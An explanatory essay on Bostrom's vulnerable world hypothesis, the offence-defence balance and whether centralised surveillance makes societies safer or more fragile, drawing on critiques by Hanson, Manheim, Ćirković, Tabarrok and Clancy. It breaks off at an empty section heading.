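# Does technology favour destruction, and does centralised monitoring make societies safer or more fragile?

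## The two claims and the terms they use

Writers on catastrophic risk study events that could kill a large share of humanity or end civilisation. Some of them argue that technology favours destruction because, as knowledge grows, the means to kill millions become cheaper and easier to get, while protection lags behind. They conclude that only close monitoring of people, backed by strong central authority, could keep civilisation safe. Critics of both claims reply that protection tends to keep pace with attack, and that a society becomes more fragile when it gathers information and power in one place.

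### Origins of the debate

In 1955 the magazine Fortune asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980. Most foresaw a fabulous future, according to a retrospective in The Free Press, but the mathematician John von Neumann, a pioneer of game theory and the computer and by then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, did not. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that for two centuries societies had absorbed the strains of industry by expanding over more land and into larger political units. Faster machines had mostly let people act over larger areas rather than in less time, because human habits and reaction times still set the pace of most activities. Now the size of the earth was limiting that expansion. He argued that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and that nuclear weapons then left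 defenders no plausible time to respond. He also expected states to alter the climate on purpose within a few decades, with effects on the far side of the globe, which has not happened on anything like the scale he imagined.

He rejected bans on particular technologies because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to separate them for long. Enforcing a ban would also require a world authority so capable that it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he put his hope in patience and a long series of small, correct decisions. His is the best-known early statement of the danger, and he did not expect central control to prevent it.

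*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, later linked the two claims and gave the debate most of its present vocabulary. Its hypothesis is that at some level of technology civilisation will very probably suffer devastation unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true. He calls today's order the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states have limited means of preventive policing, the world has limited global governance, and human motives vary widely. Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to stop a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. The "apocalyptic residual" is the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

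Replies began before the journal version appeared. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, warned against relying too heavily on stronger governance. David Manheim (2020), in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argued that civilisation could also collapse because useful technologies add up to too much complexity, even if no one intended harm. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, accused the dominant school of risk research of advocating dangerous remedies.

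### How the claims fit together

The argument that monitoring is necessary depends on three premises: technology will make mass destruction so easy that some of the people able to cause it will do so, close monitoring would catch them in time, and no milder measure would be enough. The third premise is easy to overlook when the danger looks terrible and monitoring looks effective. But even if monitoring would work, it isn't necessary if a milder measure would also prevent the destruction.

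Monitoring can work well even if technology doesn't favour destruction. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises an argument by the writer Maxwell Tabarrok that attackers and defenders both became far more capable in computing and biology over the past century, without a large shift in the balance between them. If that pattern lasts, a government could still defend surveillance as a tool against ordinary crime, but not as necessary for survival, and the public would have much less reason to accept its drawbacks.

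The danger can be real even if monitoring does not make societies safer. Monitoring citizens does little to restrain governments. Bostrom accepts that even perfect control within every state would not restrain states with strong reasons to strike first, so he treats policing within states and governance among them as separate needs. Manheim worries about breakdowns that nobody plots, and he concludes that preventive policing would not reduce them.

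### Three meanings of "biased toward destruction"

People who say technology is biased toward destruction may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

They may mean that a given effort destroys more than the same effort can protect. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since a city has no defence against them at a comparable price. But a weapon with this advantage can still be hard to obtain. By Bostrom's count, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and experts do not believe that any non-state group ever has, because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

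They may instead mean that more people gain the ability to cause destruction. The economist Matt Clancy (2024) worries about this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, where he expects advances in biology to let a wider range of states and groups engineer new viruses. Clancy draws on a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main obstacle to biological weapons had been the difficulty of the research, whereas would-be nuclear terrorists had mainly lacked materials. Skill is harder to lock up than uranium, and Clancy expects artificial intelligence to make it easier to acquire.

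The risk of an attack can rise simply because more people are able to carry one out, even if the weapon and the defence against it stay the same. Suppose that one in a million people who have a weapon capable of attacking a city would use it that way. If a thousand people have the weapon, the chance that any of them would do so is about one in a thousand. If a hundred million people have it, about a hundred of them would.

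Or they may mean that governments and companies steer research toward weapons. Von Neumann mentioned an example in passing. Reactor technology was about fifteen years old when he wrote, and for most of that time engineers had worked mainly on making plutonium and treated electric power as secondary. The physics of reactors didn't require this focus. A bias of this sort comes from budgets and orders, which people can change.

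Differential technological development starts from that freedom of choice. Its supporters want to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Bostrom, for example, would have researchers avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work more on monitoring disease outbreaks. Von Neumann had doubted that anyone could keep such technologies apart, noting that attempts to separate military science from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. Clancy finds the same figure encouraging, because transformative artificial intelligence may be close and a delay of several years could help a great deal. Whether a delay that short is enough depends on how long the protective technology takes to build. Five years would be plenty for a vaccine platform that needs three years, but nearly useless for one that needs thirty.

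### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of war developed the offence-defence balance, the standard measure of whether destruction costs less than protection. It is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to reach a given degree of success in a given kind of conflict.

An orchard owner spends $1,000 on a wall, and a thief gets over it with a $50 ladder. The thief has spent a twentieth of what the owner spent, so the balance favours attack. The owner then buys a dog for $200. The ladder is no longer enough, and the thief needs a van with a lifting platform, which costs $2,400. Attack now costs twice the $1,200 spent on defence, so the balance favours the owner. The owner's response changed the balance even though ladders stayed the same, so nobody can determine the balance from a single invention.

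The balance between attack and defence also depends on the attacker's goal. A thief who wants a bag of apples from a walled orchard may need only a ladder and a quiet night, while one who wants the whole harvest needs trucks and several hours. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, therefore prefer to speak of "an" offence-defence balance, with a separate one for each objective, form of conflict and set of actors. On this view, the question of whether technology in general favours attack is probably too broad to have a single answer.

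Even for one orchard and one kind of theft, the ratio need not stay constant. A wall around half the orchard is almost worthless, since the thief walks to the open side, so doubling the money to finish it buys far more than double the protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe quote an older definition by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones that doesn't allow for this. If a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million, he puts the balance at 3:1, which implies that $6 million is just enough to defeat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, avoid the problem by measuring the attacker's cost against the forces the defender has deployed, so the answer can differ from one level of defence to another. Studies also calculate the ratio in opposite ways, which matters when comparing them. Lynn-Jones divides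 the attacker's spending by the defender's, so a larger number means a more expensive attack, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's spending by the attacker's, so a larger number means an easier one.

The measure doesn't include how many people want to attack or how much harm a successful attack does. A place that is easy to attack suffers no harm if nobody wants to attack it.

### Monitoring and centralisation

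Monitoring means collecting information about people or their activities. Centralisation means concentrating decisions, information or force in fewer people or institutions. The two often increase together, but a society can have either without the other.

Monitoring can be intense without being centralised, as in a small village where everyone may know who visited whom last night but no office keeps a file. Production can also become centralised without close monitoring. Manheim recounts that when the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut one factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been ordering pigment from it. The carmakers depended on this highly centralised production but had not been watching closely enough to notice.

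Centralised monitoring lets one authority collect information about many people or activities and act on it. Much of the dispute is about this combination. Supporters mainly emphasise the harms that the information could help prevent, while critics worry mainly about what the authority could do with it, and above all about capture, in which people take over an institution and use it for their own ends. If designers could keep the information useful and divide the authority, both sides might get much of what they want. Bostrom sketches such a design, which he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties must all give permission before the system operates, and each official sees only what the task requires. He does not claim to know how likely it is to work in practice.

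### Average harm, collapse and fragility

"Safer" can mean having less violence in a normal year or having a lower chance of losing everyone, and a society can be safer in one sense but less safe in the other. For example, one society of a million people might lose a thousand people to violence every year, while another of the same size loses nobody in a normal year but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing everyone. Their average yearly loss is the same. Over a century, the first society survives and may learn to reduce its violence, while the second has nearly a one-in-ten chance of being wiped out, a risk that would not show up in its crime figures.

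The distinction changes conclusions. Clancy built an economic model to test whether faster science is worth its dangers. If there is no risk to civilisation, he found that it is, as long as the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15 per cent a year to mortality. In a world of eight billion people that is about twelve million deaths a year, far above the forecasts he considers best. When he added a small chance that civilisation ends, the answer depended on how much the long-run future is worth and whose forecasts to believe. The forecasts came from a tournament of 170 people, half of them subject experts and half "superforecasters" with a proven record on short-term questions. He estimates that the experts put the yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than the superforecasters did. With a gap that wide, the case for drastic measures depends heavily on judgement. Bostrom defines devastation,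 his threshold between everyday harm and extinction, as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

A system is fragile if its losses grow faster than the shocks that cause them. A shock twice as large does more than twice the damage, which is how ordinary trouble can become collapse. Manheim compares an old family farm with a modern one. The old farm needed a blacksmith and draught animals, and when one of them failed, the family could often borrow from a neighbour, because failures on different farms were mostly unrelated. A modern farm may depend on satellites, specialised chips and remote servers that thousands of other farms also use. An hour-long server outage delays the watering, but a month-long outage in a dry summer may kill the crop on all of these farms at once, leaving no neighbour to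 borrow from.

In a weakest-link problem, one local failure is enough to harm everyone. A pathogen that could kill billions after one release would create such a problem, because a single country with careless controls would endanger all the others. This is an argument for an authority with worldwide reach. But that authority could itself become a single point of failure, which is a part whose failure brings down the whole system. Bostrom warns that if a pernicious ideology or an interest group captured a world government, its rulers might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way.

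## Bostrom's argument for universal monitoring

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, a discovery or a technology. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, because it has never been particularly careful about what it draws.

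### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read this, was annoyed, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk. Bombs based on it need material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the bombs had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

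Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. If he had convinced President Roosevelt and the United States had banned nuclear physics, universities would have closed their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous. Some would have worked it out and told their friends, and scientists abroad would have discovered it independently.

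The government could then have tried to remove the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities. The survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. Even then, the danger returns as soon as people relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

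Atomic bombs happen to be hard to build, which Szilard could not have known when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom therefore considers humanity's survival so far weak evidence that it will survive the next invention.

### What the hypothesis states

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact wording, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

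No run of harmless inventions could refute the hypothesis, because the words "at some point" set no date and the next invention might always be the black ball. People can only judge the hypothesis more or less plausible.

The threshold for devastation is high. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The alternative test, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, also has no recorded precedent. In the Great Depression, world output fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He expects that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept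 far more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

The "unless" clause means that civilisation could survive a black ball by changing how it governs itself. Bostrom's standard for policing is that a state can make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. No state meets this standard today. Murders still happen in every well-run country despite efforts to prevent them, and people can tolerate this only because most murderers can't destroy a city.

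### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by how they would cause disaster. "Easy nukes" is his example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Whether a technology qualifies depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

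A "safe first strike" (Type-2a) tempts powerful states that have ordinary motives. In the later Cold War, strategists believed that missile submarines were practically impossible to find, so neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's weapons in a surprise attack. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Whichever side struck first might then survive almost unharmed, and the fear of being struck first could be enough to start a war.

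In the "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. No single actor can do this damage alone. Each driver adds a trivial amount of carbon dioxide and has a good reason to drive.

In the "surprising strangelets" scenario (Type-0), a particle physics experiment accidentally starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but Bostrom worries that such a calculation could contain a mistake. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, made one. They expected 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would add nothing to the explosion. Nielsen (2026), in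 *Which Future?*, writes that the fallout caused many deaths, though the number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. According to *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the reassurances that scientists at the particle physics laboratory CERN once gave about their experiments would meet much stronger resistance today.

Monitoring individuals mainly addresses the risk of easy nukes. Greenhouse gases build up slowly, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape punishment. In a first strike, the government itself is the attacker. The physicists in the strangelet case intend no harm, so an officer watching them would see only ordinary work.

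Even for easy nukes, Bostrom thinks policing within states might not be enough, since one country that refused to monitor its citizens could put the others at risk. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy, and he wants global governance strong enough to overrule it.

### Why Bostrom finds milder measures insufficient

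Bostrom argues for universal monitoring by ruling out the alternatives. Giving up technology altogether would require people everywhere to stop inventing, which he considers unrealistic. He also thinks it would be a catastrophe in its own right because it would mean permanent stagnation. Slowing only the dangerous technologies is more sensible and could give people more time to prepare. But it doesn't solve the problem if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

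Secrecy is unlikely to hold when many scientists could publish a dangerous result. If a hundred scientists each have a 5 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 per cent. Even if they all did, someone else could rediscover the result. Controls on materials work for enriched uranium but would be useless for glass and batteries.

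The apocalyptic residual consists of people who don't fear punishment enough to be deterred by it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, and if each of them destroyed a city, civilisation would not survive. He offers no survey or crime statistics for this share, and the argument is sensitive to it. If the true share were one in a hundred million, there would be only 80 such people. Any one of them could still cause a disaster if able to release a deadly pathogen, but 80 ruined cities would probably fall short of his threshold.

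Governments might try to shrink the residual by changing what people want. Bostrom argues that this would help little, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose that devastating civilisation would take between one and 100,000 attackers, and that each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely. Suppose also that the residual has 100,000 members, enough for any such technology to bring disaster.

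A programme that cuts the residual from 100,000 people to 50,000 then saves civilisation only if the technology needs between 50,000 and 100,000 attackers. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one tenfold range. There are five such ranges, so the programme removes 0.3/5, or about 6 per cent, of the risk. Bostrom gives 5 to 10 per cent. To remove half the risk, the programme would have to cut the residual to about 316 people. These results depend on spreading the probability evenly across the ranges. If there were good reason to think that a technology needed almost as many attackers as the residual contains, halving the residual would be very valuable.

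Ordinary selfishness is also hard to overcome. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1, this would prevent disaster only if the actual saving fell between those two figures.

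Bostrom is more hopeful about the early years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it. Employers could then screen applicants more closely, which would give governments time to prepare more lasting measures.

Bostrom faults these measures because none of them is a general solution, but together they might still prevent many disasters. If four independent measures each stopped half of all disasters, only one in sixteen would get through. The measures may not be independent, however. A bomb made of household materials from a one-line recipe would defeat both secrecy and material controls. How much universal monitoring adds therefore depends on how likely a black ball is to be that simple, and Bostrom gives no estimate.

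### The High-tech Panopticon

The Panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's high-tech version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and artificial intelligence classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and people and machines monitor the officers for abuse.

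Bostrom said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he chose the name "freedom tag" to emphasise its Orwellian character, and that some people had accused him of advocating the tag.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a price he expects falling costs might make possible, not an estimate of what the system would cost today. It works out at 38 cents per person per day, which would have to pay for the tag, the data connection, the computing, the officers and the police. He thinks that at this price the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, if it worked as advertised.

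Universal monitoring would have to work extremely well. If 8,000 people each wanted to destroy a city, a system that stopped 99 per cent of them would let 80 through. If each wanted to release a pathogen, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent would still miss eight, any one of whom could kill billions. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000, the system could miss only about one attacker in 76,000. Bostrom accepts that feasibility would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are and whether officers could tell them apart from innocent behaviour. He also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, so false alarms might not stop such a policy.

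The monitoring system would also have to exist before anyone knew which threat it was needed for. Bostrom imagines that a leading laboratory published a result last week, and that a blogger is now explaining how anybody could use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might have days or even hours to respond, whereas a reliable Panopticon would take many years to build. International agreement can take even longer. The superpowers lived in fear of nuclear war for decades and achieved only limited disarmament, although getting rid of the weapons could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars. Bostrom mentions a more encouraging precedent in a note, the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

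Bostrom's compromise is to build the system in advance but leave it on standby, using only a small part of its power until an emergency. This would still be a large intrusion, because the system could respond within hours only if people already had their tags and the officers were already trained. The officers would also need to know what to look for, and the software would need to be built to detect it. In the easy-nukes case, that means giving the recipe for a bomb to a very large workforce.

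Bostrom acknowledges that a standby system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a future ruler would only have to switch the system on. He hopes that dividing control among several independent parties would reduce this risk. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent frightened governments from rushing through a worse one in a crisis.

### What Bostrom does not claim

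Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the danger gives a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Other reasons could outweigh it, and he does not say whether they do. On the podcast he said that he instinctively sided with the "punks" who resist the state, but that on reflection he was agnostic about what would make the future go best. In Gulan Media's interview *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), published by February 2026, he judged that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from making civilisation vulnerable in this way.

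Bostrom also lists dangers in his proposal. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who know that everything they do is recorded might become bland and conventional.

Monitoring might make another kind of black ball more likely. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance could help states verify arms treaties, but unless they have a reliable way to settle disputes, he finds it equally plausible that stronger control at home would worsen conflict between them. If so, perfect policing within every country could reduce the danger from terrorists while increasing the danger of a first strike.

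Readers often miss these qualifications. A commenter on the online essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complained that it treats positions Bostrom only analyses as ones he advocates. When the other person in the exchange pointed out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with a biological black ball, the commenter replied that Bostrom would agree that many solutions are possible. Bostrom is partly responsible for the confusion. In the summary for policymakers at the start of his article, he writes that a "general capacity" to deal with inventions that let individuals kill on a huge scale would need real-time worldwide surveillance, and the word "general" is easy to miss. He thinks surveillance is necessary for protection against whatever such invention may come, which is compatible with a vaccine being enough for a particular virus.

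### Hanson's objections

Hanson accepts that governance might have benefits nobody has noticed yet, but thinks Bostrom should have looked just as hard for unnoticed harms. Bostrom's reason for not doing so was that the drawbacks of surveillance and world government were already well known. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson fears that a world government might, for example, rot, lead civilisation to destroy itself or forbid the settlement of space. He worries most about a very competent one with the wrong goals, because it could suppress rivals while humanity declined comfortably towards extinction.

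Bostrom can reply that he left it to others to weigh the benefits of monitoring against its risks, but nobody can get from his argument to a policy without doing so. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that easy mass destruction arrives this century and devastates civilisation, and that monitoring would prevent four out of five such disasters. Monitoring then removes 8 percentage points of risk. If it also adds 10 points to the chance of a permanent tyranny, and the tyranny would be as bad as the devastation, the world is better off without monitoring. These figures are invented, and a modest change to any of them could reverse the answer.

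Hanson says that people in the technology world keep warning that small groups can do more and more damage, but he has never seen a data series that shows it. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how deadly weapons are in theory. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, though, nuclear weapons score about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

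None of this refutes the hypothesis, which concerns what technology will eventually make possible. A black ball could arrive suddenly after centuries of flat data, as it does in the Szilard story. But without a trend of steadily growing danger, the case for governments to start building monitoring systems now rests mostly on thought experiments.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy, as lawyers say they lead to bad law, because it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less. Bostrom could answer that ignoring unlikely disasters is also a choice, and is sometimes fatal. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* contains a reasonable test: before acting on a remote danger, people should be confident that its probability is above some minimum and check for other dangers that are just as serious.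 Bostrom's argument doesn't yet pass this test, because he gives no minimum probability and permanent tyranny is an obvious rival danger.

Finally, Hanson worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy world's response to fears about nanotechnology. Bostrom could treat this as a reason to build better institutions early, but it is also a reason to doubt the people who would have to run the Panopticon.

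### Whether invention is a blind draw

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. Drawing from an urn is random, so he thinks Bostrom treats invention as something that happens to people, who can only police the results. Ćirković would rather identify the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He proposes a map of possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. A good mechanic can find the fault in a car because they have a rough mental map of what the parts do and which ones tend to wear out. Ćirković presents his map as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and he agrees that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough. He would try other things first, partly because he fears that surveillance could radicalise more people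 and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom had anticipated some of this. He admits that slowing dangerous technologies makes no sense if the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, so he suggests that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands tie some of them together. Ćirković acknowledges the passage in a note but calls it a mild deviation. The two disagree about how much anyone can foresee. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who say that mapping is impossible, and recalls that Orville Wright declared that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. That example is awkward for Ćirković, who wants experts to draw the map, because it also shows how badly an expert can misjudge the near future of his own field.

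A good map of undiscovered weapons would also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing information that helps attackers, and such a map would be an extreme case. Its makers would have to keep it secret, and they would face the same difficulties as Szilard, who identifies the black ball first in the easy-nukes story but still can't stop others from finding it.

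## Whether destruction gets easier faster than protection

Hanson could not find a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage. Without such data, people who expect destruction to outpace protection argue from mechanisms, such as the attacker's freedom to keep trying or the low price of a weapon compared with its target. Defenders can counter most of these, though some countermeasures need time or cooperation that may be missing.

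### One success among many attempts

Attackers can fail thousands of times and still cause a disaster if one of them succeeds. If each of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of carrying out a devastating attack, the chance of at least one success within a year would be about 55 per cent (1 − 0.9999^8,000). Over ten years, a success would be almost certain.

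The risk depends on the number of attackers multiplied by each one's chance of success. If 8,000 people were willing to attack and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year, cutting their number to 80 or cutting each one's chance to one in a million would reduce the yearly risk to 0.8 per cent. A government that can't find the attackers can therefore get the same protection by making attacks harder.

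The calculation assumes that one attacker's failure is not evidence about the others' chances. Suppose instead that the weapon has a one-in-ten chance of working at all, and that if it does, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it successfully. The average chance per person is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of any success in the first year drops from 55 per cent to 10 per cent. A year without a successful attack would then be strong evidence that the weapon doesn't work.

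Each attacker's chance of success is low partly because practical skill is scarce. If an attack has ten steps and an amateur has a 40 per cent chance of completing each one, all ten succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. If better instruction raised the chance per step to 60 per cent, about 1 in 165 attempts would succeed, and the 8,000 people would succeed about 48 times a year. If defenders instead cut the chance per step to 30 per cent, an attack would succeed about once every 21 years.

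Clancy cites a 2023 experiment in which Soice and colleagues used language models as tutors for developing biological weapons. Critics objected that the experiment did not compare the models with an ordinary search engine. Much laboratory skill is also tacit, learned by practice and seldom written down, so Clancy was unsure how far such tutoring could take a beginner. He does expect AI to make skill easier to acquire.

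Past forecasts give a little evidence about how often attackers succeed. In a 2014 report, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up their estimates and got 1.23 attacks at the low end, 2.75 in the middle and 5.4 at the high end, but there was apparently only one. He takes this as a sign that the experts were too pessimistic. The evidence is weak, though, because an expected 2.75 attacks would produce one or none about a quarter of the time.

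### Cheap attacks on expensive targets

*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that cheap, fragile technologies capable of disproportionate damage are increasing the destructive power of individuals faster than states can improve their defences. It calls these technologies "glass cannons" and gives examples but no measurements. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims more narrowly that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to protect against. By its calculation, one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.

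Tabarrok thinks such comparisons exaggerate the harm because they let the attacker adapt but not the defender. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any countermeasure that works and costs less than the carriers it would save. The defender's loss is therefore at most the price of the cheapest adequate countermeasure, and the more a weapon threatens, the more countermeasures become worth buying. In the nineteenth century an assassin had to get close to an American president, because guns were inaccurate at long range. Accurate rifles removed that protection, and the Secret Service responded with an armoured car and bulletproof glass.

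Tabarrok compares the fear of cheap weapons to earlier predictions that scarce oil would cause economic collapse. When oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel, a plastics maker who can substitute $150 worth of vegetable oil pays $150 rather than $200. In the same way, a new weapon makes defenders switch to their next best option, and they bear only the extra cost of that option.

This argument works only if an adequate countermeasure exists, and nobody has developed an affordable one against nuclear missiles, despite the great value of cities. The defender also needs time to adapt. A navy that loses one carrier to drones can still protect the rest, but a civilisation that loses most of its people to a pathogen may not get another chance to defend itself.

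Nuclear weapons also show why the price of a weapon can be misleading. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculated that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The American B83 bomb, which yields up to 1.2 megatonnes, cost only about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 money, including its development. But the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost more than $20 billion. Only a state that already has the factories and the material can build bombs at the lower price, so that price is a poor guide to what a small group could afford.

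Defenders have far more people and money than attackers. If the residual has 8,000 members, everyone else outnumbers them by about a million to one. How much this helps depends on whether defenders can share their protection. A guard at one reservoir doesn't protect the next, so the cost of guarding rises with the number of targets, but once researchers develop a vaccine, it can protect billions of people. Garfinkel and Dafoe have modelled how the balance changes as both sides spend more.

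Shared protection is also hard to fund because everyone would like somebody else to pay. The Secret Service is responsible for buying a president's bulletproof glass, but nobody has the same responsibility towards all of humanity. Nielsen points out that markets undersupply safety for this reason, and suggests taxing technologies that impose risks on others, possibly including an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. Tabarrok's argument is therefore most convincing for weapons that threaten a single rich owner, and weaker for threats to everyone.

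### Protection that arrives late

A weapon needs to work only once in one place to do harm, while protection often has to reach almost everyone. Clancy estimates that a scientific discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology in the leading countries and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. He bases the 54-year figure on income and life expectancy. At its usual growth rate, average world income would take about 62 years from 2019 to reach that year's American level, and world life expectancy in 2019 matched that of the United States in 1976. An engineered virus, by contrast, could spread worldwide in weeks or months.

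Artificial intelligence could widen this gap because it speeds up some work more than other work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade, with computational biology speeding up more than work that needs slow experiments, such as drug development. Institutions may lag too. In the United States, the regulator held its meeting to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results. The paper suggests this was partly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice. If technology advanced ten times faster but people thought and acted no faster, they would have as little time to respond as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

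Clancy's 74 years is an average for ordinary times, but science can move much faster in a crisis. After May 2020, about 5 per cent of new academic papers concerned COVID-19, and researchers started more clinical trials of treatments than is typical for diseases expected to cause as many deaths. The American institute that funds research on infections had earlier received large budget increases in response to AIDS and to fears of bioterrorism. Clancy expects a similar response if engineered pandemics become a prominent threat. He also notes that forecasters think an engineered pandemic that the world survives is much more likely than one it doesn't, so there may well be a warning, unless the worst attack comes first.

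Some protection can also be in place before anyone knows which pathogen to expect, which avoids much of the delay. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends germ-killing ultraviolet light in indoor spaces, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems to detect new diseases.

### Recipes for ruin

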